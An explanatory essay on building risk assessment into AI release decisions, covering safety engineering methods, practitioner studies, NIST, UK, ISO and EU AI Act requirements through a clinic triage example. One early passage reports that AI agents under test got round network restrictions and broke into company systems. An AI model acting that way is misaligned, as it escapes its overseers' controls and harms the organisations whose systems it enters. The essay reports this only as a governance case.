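# Building Risk Assessment into the Decisions of AI Organisations: Regulatory Requirements and Safety Engineering Methods

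## Risk assessment, decision points and safety engineering

Risk assessment means finding out how a product or activity could hurt people, how likely that is and how bad it would be. Organisations that develop artificial intelligence assess their systems before release and while customers are using them. They run tests, ask experts what could go wrong and fill in impact assessments. The findings protect people only if they can change what the organisation builds, releases or withdraws. Often they cannot, because the people who decide on a release are not required to act on the risks a team reports, and the product goes out on the planned date.

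A case of this kind at OpenAI came to light in September 2026. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, two employees had e-mailed top executives to warn that security around the company's models was inadequate. The executives told them that tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July, AI agents under test at the company got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The executives who received the warning were not obliged to act on it, though nobody can say whether doing so would have prevented the break-ins.

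The pattern also occurs outside AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what past disasters could teach AI developers, describes a case at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bond portfolio. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

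### The basic terms

An imaginary clinic receives 2,000 messages a day from its patients. An AI assistant labels each message urgent or routine and drafts a reply. Nurses finish the urgent queue before they start the routine one. On a normal day, 40 of the messages are truly urgent, such as one from a man who feels pressure in his chest.

| Term | Meaning | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, safety or rights, or to things they depend on | A patient having a heart attack reaches hospital too late |
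| Hazard | A state or source that can lead to harm under some conditions | An urgent message lies unread for longer than the patient can safely wait |
| Risk | The combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be | How often such delays injure patients, taken together with how serious the injuries are |
| Control measure | Any step that removes a hazard, makes harm less likely or makes it less severe | A fixed rule sends every message containing "chest pain" to the urgent queue |
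| Residual risk | The risk that remains after control measures are in place | Some patients describe a heart attack in other words, and the rule misses them |
| Decision point | A moment at which someone with authority commits the organisation to start, continue, release, change or withdraw an AI system | The clinic's director decides whether to switch the assistant on |

Some sources use these terms differently. For example, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute reserves "harm" for damage that has already happened and uses "hazard" for the probability of future harm, which makes likelihood part of the hazard. The table keeps likelihood under risk so that assessors can ask whether a dangerous state can arise at all before estimating how often it will.

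### Hazards and component failures

A hazard is a condition of the whole system, including the people who work with it. It can exist even when no component has failed, that is, when every component does what its specification requires.

Suppose the specification for the clinic's assistant requires it to catch every urgent message and allows it to put one routine message in ten into the urgent queue by mistake. If the assistant just meets this specification, the urgent queue holds the 40 urgent messages plus 196 of the 1,960 routine ones. If a nurse spends three minutes on each, reading all 236 takes almost twelve hours, and the man with pressure in his chest may wait for much of the day. This delay is a hazard, even though no component has failed. A component can also fail without creating a hazard. If the drafting function breaks down and the nurses write their own replies, nobody is in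 danger as long as they keep up with the queue.

A high accuracy score can hide serious errors. An assistant that labelled every message routine would be right 98 per cent of the time but would miss all 40 urgent messages.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses the definition of a hazard given by Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering for software-controlled systems. She defines it as a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to an accident under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. This definition helps designers focus on what they can control. A hospital cannot control when a patient has a heart attack and a carmaker cannot control the weather, but each can control whether its own system is in a dangerous state at that moment. Designers who concentrate on such states have more freedom to remove them.

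Kroll and colleagues cite a real case from American healthcare that closely resembles the invented one. A machine learning model helped to pick out high-risk patients for additional care, and its developers used the cost of each patient's past treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure concealed it, and checking how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

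The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also argues that an organisation can reduce hazards one component at a time without reducing harm. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities concentrated on the broken levee and built a flood control system for $14.5 billion. This did not repair the hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure that had also contributed to the deaths. The essay criticises AI developers for testing and patching the model because it is the part they own.

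### Safety engineering

Safety engineering is a set of analyses and management practices for controlling dangerous situations. Engineers look for hazards and possible failures, work out how these could affect people, trace the causes, choose control measures and monitor the system in use. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) dates the discipline to around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that avoidable design flaws had caused many of their losses. Some of its ideas are older. Early in the twentieth century, factory owners and machine builders blamed workers for injuries caused by new machinery. Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 text that instead proposed building machines so that operators could not proceed without taking the steps needed for safety.

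Aerospace, nuclear power, medical devices and the car industry all use safety engineering. The two methods most relevant to what follows are Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). FMEA lists how each function of a system can fail and ranks the failures. Engineers have applied it to the space shuttle and to American nuclear plants. STPA, the newer method, finds hazards by examining how the parts of a system control one another. NASA and the nuclear and aviation industries have used it.

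It is harder to say how much credit the methods deserve. Rismani and colleagues say that safety engineering has greatly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices, but they add that medical device and car companies adopted it while regulation and the companies themselves were also changing, so the analysis was only one of several factors. At a roundtable of British engineers, which BCS's *AI Regulation* summarises, the systems engineer Chris Elliott attributed aviation's safety record to the thorough investigation of every crash. Several participants also said that software developers lack skill in safety techniques, so an AI company that wanted to copy these industries would have to begin with training.

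### The argument for decision points

Rismani and colleagues argue that, for new policies and regulations to work, organisations need to build the assessment and mitigation of risk "into organizational decision points", and that safety engineering could support this. They connect risk assessment to decisions in a single sentence of the discussion in their paper, which they released in 2022 and published in 2023 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

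They cite Dobbe's chapter in support. The phrase about decision points is their own, but the chapter contains the reasoning behind it. Dobbe argues that because developers do not control every condition that leads to an accident, a hazard analysis should shape the technical design and, at the same time, what Leveson calls the safety control structure, which is the arrangement of people and institutions who must enforce each safety constraint, monitor it and report back. His example is a 2016 Tesla crash in Florida that killed a driver using Autopilot. American investigators found that the design let drivers disengage from driving for long periods and use the feature in ways the manufacturer had warned against. Preventing a repeat means changing the car or restricting where and how people may use the feature, and someone has to decide on either measure. It follows fairly directly that this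 person should have the analysis when deciding and give it weight.

Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count warning, auditing or recommending a stop as control. In their definition, control requires identifiable people who can prevent or interrupt an action in time, and who answer for it if they fail to. Kroll and colleagues draw the distinction earlier, according to whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a certain concern as decisive or argues the matter afresh each time. If, for example, a nurse tests the clinic's assistant and finds that it mislabels one urgent message in ten, that would be four patients a day. This result decides the matter if the director has already promised to leave the assistant off at that error rate, but it is only information if the director may switch it on whatever the figure.

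These arguments are reasonable and have precedents in other industries, but they are not experimental results. Neither Dobbe nor Rismani and colleagues compared AI organisations that tie assessments to decisions with organisations that do not. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that the methods leave some things out. A safety analysis of software that guesses people's gender from their faces might make the software marginally safer, but it would not answer the objection that nobody should automate such a judgement.

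### What practitioners described in 2022

The paper is based on interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies. The lead author conducted them between June and August 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, so they are now useful as a historical record. The participants worked on what the paper calls social and ethical risks, which include harm to users and to society. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. Most interviews lasted about an hour. Participants first described how they assessed and reduced risks. The interviewer then introduced each safety method in roughly five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and discussed it with them for ten minutes.

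Four of the six companies had formal ethics review teams or programmes, but not every product went through them. Rismani and colleagues report that adoption was patchy where review was opt-in. Companies rewarded product teams for launches and research teams for publications, so an assessment that delayed either looked like a drawback. One ethics analyst said of the product teams that "they just want to launch the product". A research scientist expected such a team to say that a proposed safeguard was nice, but that the team's performance wasn't measured that way.

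Responsibility was also unclear. One product manager could not say whether the research team or the product managers should check that a test dataset represented the people it was meant to represent. A programme manager described teams that tried to assess risks without guidance and worried, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" The people who assessed risks often could not act on what they found. Ethicists and social scientists tended to work outside the product teams, which freed them from the pressure to launch but meant they had to persuade the engineers who could change the model. Resources and the product team's priorities determined which fixes went ahead.

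If all these conditions held in the clinic, the project team could choose whether to consult the safety nurse. The nurse's advice could only delay a launch on which the team's bonuses depend, and the nurse would have no say over the switch. Even a very good method of analysis would not help the nurse much in that position.

Participants liked the structure that FMEA and STPA offered, but several doubted that their companies would adopt the methods. One product manager found them "so far from where our engineering culture is at". These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, and five minutes is very little time to learn either method. Most participants worked in North America, and four of the six companies were large multinationals. The researchers also looked for people who work on these risks, so the interviews give the assessors' view of the release decision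 and much less of the executives' view. Thirty interviews can show how such problems arise, but not how common they were.

### What later studies add

Much has changed since, at least on paper. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. The early studies describe enthusiasts who improvised, while those from 2023 onwards describe dedicated posts, routine fairness tests and, in places, documentation that counts towards an employee's performance targets. Some companies have turned voluntary guidelines into mandatory checklists and internal audits. Leading firms have set risk thresholds that a tool must meet before deployment, which is close to what Rismani and colleagues had asked for.

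Priorities have changed less. In more than 120 of the 161 papers, companies give this work lower priority than the rest of AI development, and staff who propose something that would cost money or delay a launch frequently meet resistance from leadership. Start-ups do worse than large firms. That count combines all the years, so it can't show whether the resistance is fading, but Deng and colleagues find it in papers from 2024 and 2025 as well as in the oldest ones. Most of the evidence also comes from interviews, which 106 of the studies used, while only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can establish that a company has a threshold, but they are a poor way to learn how often it has stopped anything.

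A close study of one technology organisation gives reason for caution about forms and checklists. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports on meetings held there from April to November 2023. The governance team had written templates, workflows and training modules for responsible AI (RAI), but the data scientists largely ignored them. One developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation made them mandatory. Another team filled them in afterwards, too late to influence its decisions, solely to show clients that it had complied. The researchers later ran an experiment with 29 practitioners. Those who saw vivid stories of how systems like theirs could hurt people spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who saw plainer stories, though the experiment did not follow any product through to release.

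Newer products have brought the old difficulties with them. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps with some independence. IBM had an AI ethics board and company-wide governance software at the time. The developers nevertheless ranked risks largely by what they would do to the product's success:

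- 14 of the 35 gave weight to the quality of the agent's work, 13 to whether users would adopt it and 11 to regulation.
- 15 described limited ownership of risks, for instance where another team had built the component in question.
- 22 mentioned the engineering cost of safeguards, and nine had put safeguards off under time pressure.

One developer said "I'm the tech guy" and left the remaining risk to the organisation. These developers all work at one company, but their views resemble those in the 2022 interviews, and the resemblance is more telling because the two groups have different roles. That 11 of them mentioned regulation is consistent with Deng and colleagues' finding that practitioners often win support for this work by pointing to the law.

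Some of the companies that build the most capable models now have internal panels that deliberate on how to design and review new systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 providers on risk governance, which includes named risk owners, go/no-go procedures and routes for escalating concerns. The median score was 20 per cent, with a range from 7 per cent for Cohere to 49 per cent for Anthropic. No provider had a central function to coordinate its management of AI risks. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit, and eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer. Only Anthropic had a dedicated post, and it was unclear whether the holder makes the decisions or advises on and challenges those of others. A low score can mean either that a company does not follow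 a practice or that its framework does not mention it.

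## What guidance, standards and law require

Most leading AI companies have not published clear rules on who may stop a release. Governments and standards bodies have written texts that could fill this gap, but these vary widely in how binding they are. An American framework and a British toolkit are guidance that organisations may ignore. International standards bind only organisations that adopt them or whose customers insist on them. The EU AI Act is law, but its duties for the categories of AI system it classes as high-risk, which include risk management, will not apply before December 2027. All these texts call for organisations to assess risks. They vary more in whether they require anyone to act on the results.

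### The American framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, released its framework in January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. The clinic's management decides who looks after the risks of AI and how they report to the director.
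- **Map** covers what the system is for, who uses it and whom it could hurt. The clinic finds out how patients describe emergencies and what nurses do with the labels.
- **Measure** covers tests and other analysis. The clinic counts the urgent messages that the assistant misses.
- **Manage** covers the response. The clinic ranks the risks, adds control measures, or gives up the project.

Governing continues at every stage, while mapping, measuring and managing apply to a particular system at particular points in its life. NIST divides these functions into subcategories, each describing a result the organisation should achieve. Five of these subcategories directly concern decisions.

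| Subcategory | Result | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.3 | The organisation has a process for deciding how much risk management a system needs, given the risk it tolerates | An assistant that sorts medical messages gets a fuller analysis than one that books meeting rooms |
| GOVERN 2.3 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI | The director answers for switching the assistant on |
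| MAP 1.5 | The organisation determines its risk tolerances and writes them down | Management records how many missed urgent messages it would tolerate |
| MANAGE 1.1 | The organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed | The director decides whether the assistant goes into use |
| MANAGE 1.4 | The organisation documents the residual risks to those who acquire or use the system | The supplier tells the clinic which kinds of heart attack message the "chest pain" rule misses |

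These five subcategories contain most of what a decision point needs: a written limit, a decision on whether to proceed and executives who answer for it. But none of them obliges the executives to refuse when the residual risk exceeds the tolerance they wrote down, requires a signature, or sets a date by which the documents must exist. An introductory passage in the framework goes further, advising organisations to stop development and deployment safely when a risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, until they can manage the risk. Each organisation still judges for itself what is unacceptable.

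An organisation can therefore follow the NIST framework without learning whether it may use a particular system. It could complete every subcategory, record a very generous risk tolerance and still release a dangerous product. NIST did not intend the framework to license products. It describes the framework as voluntary, non-sector-specific and "use-case agnostic", so that organisations of any size can apply it to any system. A limit on missed emergencies, for example, would be irrelevant to a company that recommends films. NIST's approach is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest part of the work to the organisation, which has to set the limit and give someone the power to enforce it.

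NIST is revising the framework. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instructions do not mention how organisations make decisions. In August 2026 NIST described the new version as in progress, so version 1.0 remained in use. The agency has also been adding profiles, each of which adapts the framework to one field. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile.

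### The British toolkit

The British government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) on 8 September. It is for public sector teams that design, buy or run AI products, and it follows the Orange Book, the government's general handbook on risk. It sets out roles in more detail than NIST's framework. Senior leaders decide how much risk the organisation will take. A team that includes lawyers, security staff, engineers, experts in the field and the eventual users identifies risks, ideally with an AI governance officer overseeing the process. If the clinic belonged to a British public body, its nurses would help to identify the risks instead of having to persuade a project team from outside.

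The guidance comes closest to a decision rule in its provision on risk appetite, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of a benefit. It recommends setting the appetite for the whole organisation if possible, aligning it with the department's wider risk appetite and, ideally, having the departmental board sign it off. Teams then score each risk for likelihood and impact and compare it with the appetite before planning a response. A team that follows this order has a limit from the board before it chooses any control measures, and cannot adjust that limit to suit its project.

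According to the toolkit, defining risk appetite is the hardest part of the exercise, particularly for AI. Its reason for doing so anyway may appeal to people who think risk assessment slows projects down. Without a clear and measurable appetite, teams do not know what they may do, and their projects get stuck. A stated limit lets them go ahead with anything within it.

A team can avoid a risk, limit it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. Acceptance is appropriate when the risk is within the organisation's tolerance. However, the guidance on these options does not specify who may accept a risk on the department's behalf, or give a procedure for a team that wants to exceed that tolerance.

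Reassessment is also optional. In British government projects, a team tries out prototypes in the Alpha phase, then builds the service and lets real users try it in the Beta phase. The toolkit gives the end of each phase as an example of when a team "may consider" assessing the risks again, along with updates to a model that the team monitors for declining performance. The ends of the phases are sensible times to reassess, because an assessment after Alpha can still influence the Beta version and one after Beta can still prevent the full launch. But a team that skipped both would not breach the guidance, and the project manager might well be tempted to skip them if the launch were already late.

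### The ISO management standards

ISO 31000, the general guidelines on risk management from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's own, so a single list of risks can include a lawsuit, a lost contract and an injured patient. The guidelines describe a cycle in which an organisation sets criteria, identifies and evaluates risks, treats them and monitors the outcome. They encourage managers to make this cycle part of ordinary decisions. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies the same cycle to AI and adds sources of risk typical of it, such as poor training data. Both documents contain recommendations, so auditors cannot certify an organisation against them.

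ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements that an organisation must meet to be certified. The organisation must run a management system for AI, assess its AI risks, consider the consequences of its systems for individuals and society, and choose control measures. Designated managers must then approve the plan for treating the risks and accept the residual ones. This goes further than NIST, which does not require approval from particular people. However, the organisation still picks those managers and writes the criteria they apply. A certificate shows that the management system meets the standard, not that a given product is safe enough to release.

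An organisation can reduce its own risk without reducing the risk to patients. If the clinic insures itself against claims, it reduces the risk to its finances, which ISO 31000 treats as a legitimate response, but the man with pressure in his chest is no safer. The British toolkit has the same problem, because it defines a risk as a possible event that affects the organisation's objectives and lists transferring liability to a third party among the possible treatments. An assessor who reports to executives under either text should therefore keep risks to patients separate from risks to the budget, because a combined total can improve while the danger to patients stays the same.

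### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act gives most of its risk management duties to the provider, the body that develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system, such as a clinic that buys its assistant. If the clinic's own staff build the assistant, the clinic is also the provider, because the Act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service.

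A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Article 6(1) covers AI that is itself a product regulated by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Medical devices are an example. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, law enforcement and the triage of patients in emergency healthcare. The clinic's assistant might qualify under Article 6(1) if it counts as a medical device, or under Article 6(2) if sorting patients' messages amounts to emergency triage.

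Under the Act, a provider can argue that a system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. The clinic's supplier might say that sorting messages into two queues is a narrow procedural task. That argument looks weak medically and probably legally, since the label determines how soon a nurse reads a message. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but to claim it, the provider must document its assessment before release, register the system and show the assessment to the authorities on request.

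### The new dates

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the duties on Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those on regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its preamble gives as reasons that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that compliance would have cost more without the delay. If a system belongs to both groups, its provider must follow the assessment procedure in the product law, but the article on dates has no rule for which date applies.

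The regulation, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also contains an exemption for older systems. A system already on the market by the relevant date must meet the high-risk duties only if its provider later makes significant changes to the design. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. If the supplier lawfully sells its first assistant as an Annex III system in November 2027, it can still sell the same design in 2029 without meeting these duties, even if a competitor that launched in January 2028 has to meet all of them. This gives companies a reason to hurry a release. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

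By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that it can limit the overlapping duties on makers of regulated products, including the duties in Articles 9 and 17. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the Act's risk and quality management with the requirements of product law. Machinery is now largely outside the Act's direct scope, so the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

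### Article 9: risk management

The Omnibus left the wording of Article 9 alone, as one can see in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text. The article requires a documented risk management system that runs throughout the life of the AI system, with regular reviews. It has four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The clinic's supplier would list urgent messages that land in the routine queue, and urgent ones that wait behind false alarms.
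2. Estimate and evaluate the risks, both in intended use and in misuse that one could reasonably foresee. Nurses might stop opening the routine queue on busy days because they have come to trust the labels.
3. Evaluate other risks that emerge from monitoring after release. Patients might learn that certain words get a quicker answer and begin to use them for minor complaints.
4. Adopt measures aimed at the risks found in the first step.

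Read literally, the last step covers only risks in intended use. A later paragraph mostly closes this gap by requiring providers to remove or reduce the risks identified and evaluated under all the steps.

Article 9 applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through development and design, or by supplying adequate technical information. It can be read as covering the clinic's twelve-hour queue, because the supplier can lower the rate of false alarms that fills the queue and tell the clinic how many messages to expect. The supplier might still regard the queue as the clinic's problem because it cannot hire more nurses. It would probably never notice the hazard if it looked only for failures of its own software.

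#### Acceptable risk and the order of control measures

After the provider has taken its risk management measures, the residual risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the overall residual risk of the system. The second condition matters because small risks add up. If ten independent hazards each have a one in 1,000 chance of seriously injuring a patient in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is almost one in 100. A team that approved each risk separately might never have considered the combined risk.

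The Act also fixes an order for choosing control measures. Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design and development, as far as is technically feasible. Where appropriate, they add mitigation and control measures for the risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give deployers the information that the Act requires and, where appropriate, training. The clinic's supplier might proceed like this:

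- **Design.** It retrains the assistant so that one routine message in 100, instead of one in ten, enters the urgent queue by mistake. The queue shrinks from 236 messages to about 60. At three minutes each, a nurse can read them in three hours instead of almost twelve.
- **Control.** It adds an alarm that sounds when an urgent message has gone unread for 15 minutes.
- **Information and training.** It explains to the nurses that some patients describe a heart attack as indigestion or a sore arm, and that the assistant may label such messages routine.

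The order puts measures that work by themselves ahead of measures that depend on people's attention. A nurse may forget the training on a busy afternoon, but the shorter queue still helps. The manufacturer's warnings did not prevent the fatal Tesla crash in Florida.

For decisions inside a company, the words "technically feasible" may be the most useful in Article 9, because they do not mention cost or launch dates. A product manager who wants to replace a redesign with a paragraph in the manual would have to show that the redesign cannot be done, or that design cannot reduce the remaining risk. There is some room for argument, because Article 9 also refers to an appropriate balance between measures that serve the Act's different requirements. Even so, an engineer who wants time for a safeguard can cite a legal text, which many of the IBM developers who postponed safeguards under time pressure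 could not easily do.

#### Tests with thresholds fixed in advance

Providers must test a high-risk system during development as appropriate, and in any case before release. They may test it under real-world conditions if they follow the Act's separate rules for such tests. Testing helps them select control measures and check that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 9(8), providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's purpose.

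The clinic's supplier might decide beforehand that the assistant may miss at most one urgent message in 100, and that a test must support this with 95 per cent confidence. An assistant that misses 1 per cent of urgent messages still has a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of catching all of them in a test of 100, so a perfect result on that test is weak evidence. With 299 messages, the chance falls just below 5 per cent. The supplier therefore needs at least 299 urgent messages, about a week's worth at the clinic, and the assistant must get every one right. If the supplier wants to allow for a few misses, it needs a larger test. The calculation is valid only if the sample resembles the messages that patients send.

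If a team does not fix a threshold in advance, it could find three misses in 100 and then claim that it had always considered 5 per cent good enough. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department did something similar after its stress test. Under Article 9, a provider would find such a revision hard to defend if it had kept a dated record of the original threshold. The provider still chooses the metric and threshold, but they must suit the purpose. An overall accuracy score would not suit the clinic, for example, because it can be high even when emergencies are missed.

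If a system's residual risk is not acceptable, the system does not comply with the AI Act and the provider may not place it on the market. The article does not state this consequence, but it follows from Article 16, which requires providers to ensure that their systems comply and to complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for checking compliance, before release. The AI Act is much stricter here than NIST's framework, under which an organisation may proceed despite a bad result.

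### Article 17: who is responsible

Article 9 requires an acceptable residual risk but does not name the person who judges it. Article 17 goes some way towards filling the gap. It obliges providers to run a quality management system, which means written policies, procedures and instructions for developing and checking their products. These must cover, among other things:

- the design of the system and the way the provider verifies it
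- tests before, during and after development, and how often they take place
- the handling of data
- the risk management system under Article 9
- the handling of modifications, monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents
- an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for all of this

The accountability framework is the place to record who may accept which risk, and the provider decides what goes into it. The wording does not expressly prohibit a company from giving the final decision to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, and it does not guarantee safety staff a veto. A company could produce a documented framework by writing down its existing arrangements, even if they have all the faults that practitioners described in 2022. But staff would at least know whom to address, and a supervisory authority could later ask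 that person why the release went ahead.

The Act does require one signature, on the EU declaration of conformity. Before release, the provider must draw up this formal statement that the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must give the name and function of the person who signs it. Those requirements include an acceptable residual risk, so the signatory also vouches that the residual risk is acceptable. This is the nearest thing in the Act to a formal acceptance of risk. The provider must keep the declaration, the technical documentation and the quality management papers for ten years after release. The Act does not say that the signatory must have read the risk analysis, but anyone who signs ought to ask for it first.

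Outside bodies check only some of this before release. According to the European Union's preamble to the Omnibus, the only Annex III systems that independent bodies currently assess are biometric ones, such as those that identify people by their faces. Providers assess the other Annex III systems themselves. For a medical device or another regulated product, the assessment follows the product law, which often involves an independent body. Whether anyone outside the supplier examines the clinic's assistant before release could therefore depend on whether it counts as a medical device.

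The effort that Article 17 demands must be proportionate to the size of the organisation. The Omnibus also allows small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises to comply with parts of the article in a simplified form, which previously only the very smallest companies could do. The required level of protection stays the same. Banks and other financial institutions can rely on their existing governance rules for most of the quality management system, but not for risk management, monitoring after release or incident reports.

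The clinic's director must separately decide whether to switch the assistant on. Osborne Clarke's text shows that the supplier's instructions for use must state the accuracy the clinic can expect, the circumstances that could lower it, and the known or foreseeable conditions of use that could endanger people. The system must also allow the clinic's staff to disregard or override a label and to stop the assistant safely. If the clinic is a public body, or a private one that provides a public service, Article 27 may oblige it to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The Act leaves the clinic to decide how many missed messages would keep the assistant switched off.

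### The draft standard for risk management

The EU relies largely on European standards to specify what makes a risk "acceptable" or a threshold "appropriate" in practice. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes harmonised. Authorities then presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

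The standard for Article 9 is still a draft. The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to develop it, and their draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228, went out for comment in May 2026. According to its cover, the document is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice, so a company that builds its procedures on it now risks having to revise them.

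The draft comes from a different tradition than ISO 31000. According to its introduction, it is based on established principles of "product-safety-focused risk management", and its scope excludes risks faced by organisations. It describes the risk of harm as a combination of probability and severity. It takes its definition of a risk management file, the records of the whole process, from ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices. Its structure also resembles that of ISO 14971, and a medical device manufacturer would find most of the contents list familiar.

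ISO 14971 ties risk assessment closely to release. Top management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The manufacturer then writes criteria into a plan for each device, analyses the hazards and applies control measures, in much the same order as Article 9. Before selling the device, it must review whether it has carried out the plan and whether the overall residual risk is acceptable. The plan has to assign this review to people with the appropriate authority. Companies that make pacemakers or infusion pumps have worked this way for years, so an AI provider can hire people with this experience.

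The CEN-CENELEC draft follows a similar sequence. It has clauses on management's responsibilities, a policy for setting criteria, the hierarchy of risk control and the evaluation of overall residual risk. A risk management review follows that evaluation, as in the medical standard. The draft has separate clauses on criteria for individual residual risks and for overall residual risk, which matches the two conditions in Article 9.

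#### Criteria without levels

The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971 contains almost the same sentence about manufacturers. This appears to repeat the weakness of NIST's framework, which lets a company choose any risk tolerance.

There are good reasons for leaving the levels open. A committee in Brussels cannot know how many missed messages a clinic can safely tolerate. If nurses check the routine queue every hour, they will find most missed emergencies quickly, but the same error rate could be fatal at a clinic that leaves the queue until evening. The standard also has to cover systems that sort job applications or control water supplies, and no single level would suit them all. A fixed level would also soon be out of date, and companies that could do better would have little reason to try.

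Two suppliers can therefore comply formally with very different limits. One might accept missing one urgent message in 100, which at the clinic comes to about 146 a year, while the other might accept missing one in ten, or about 1,460 a year. Both would have an objective criterion. The supplier with the looser limit would still have to justify it, because under the draft providers should take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account when they judge whether a system is fit for the market. If competing products miss one urgent message in 100, it is hard to call a rate ten times higher acceptable. The draft also includes an annex on objective evidence for the criteria. These provisions narrow the choice of limit but do not set one, so regulators and courts may have to decide disputed cases.

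Even a criterion the company set for itself can settle a dispute about a release, as the director's promise about the error rate would at the clinic. Management can still raise the limit, but it must do so openly and on the record. Where assessors have had little influence, this requirement may matter more than the exact limit.

Risks to fundamental rights are harder to assess. ISO 14971 covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment, and engineers can often estimate how frequent and severe these harms will be. The AI Act adds rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and the draft standard devotes an annex to them, including a part on criteria for acceptable interference. It is not obvious that a low probability of unlawful discrimination can offset its severity, as it can for a broken bone. Companies with medical device experience will have less to draw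 on here, and this part of the standard may well need the most revision.

### The first harmonised standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, and links it mainly to Article 17. Providers can therefore already rely on a harmonised standard for the quality management system, but the standard for the risk management within that system is still a draft. A certificate for EN 18286 would not in itself show that a particular product's risks are acceptable.

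The other standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed both the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 and its extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development of the standards more transparent. The request is reasonable because technical committees will have much influence on what an "acceptable" risk means in practice.

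### Requirements and methods by decision

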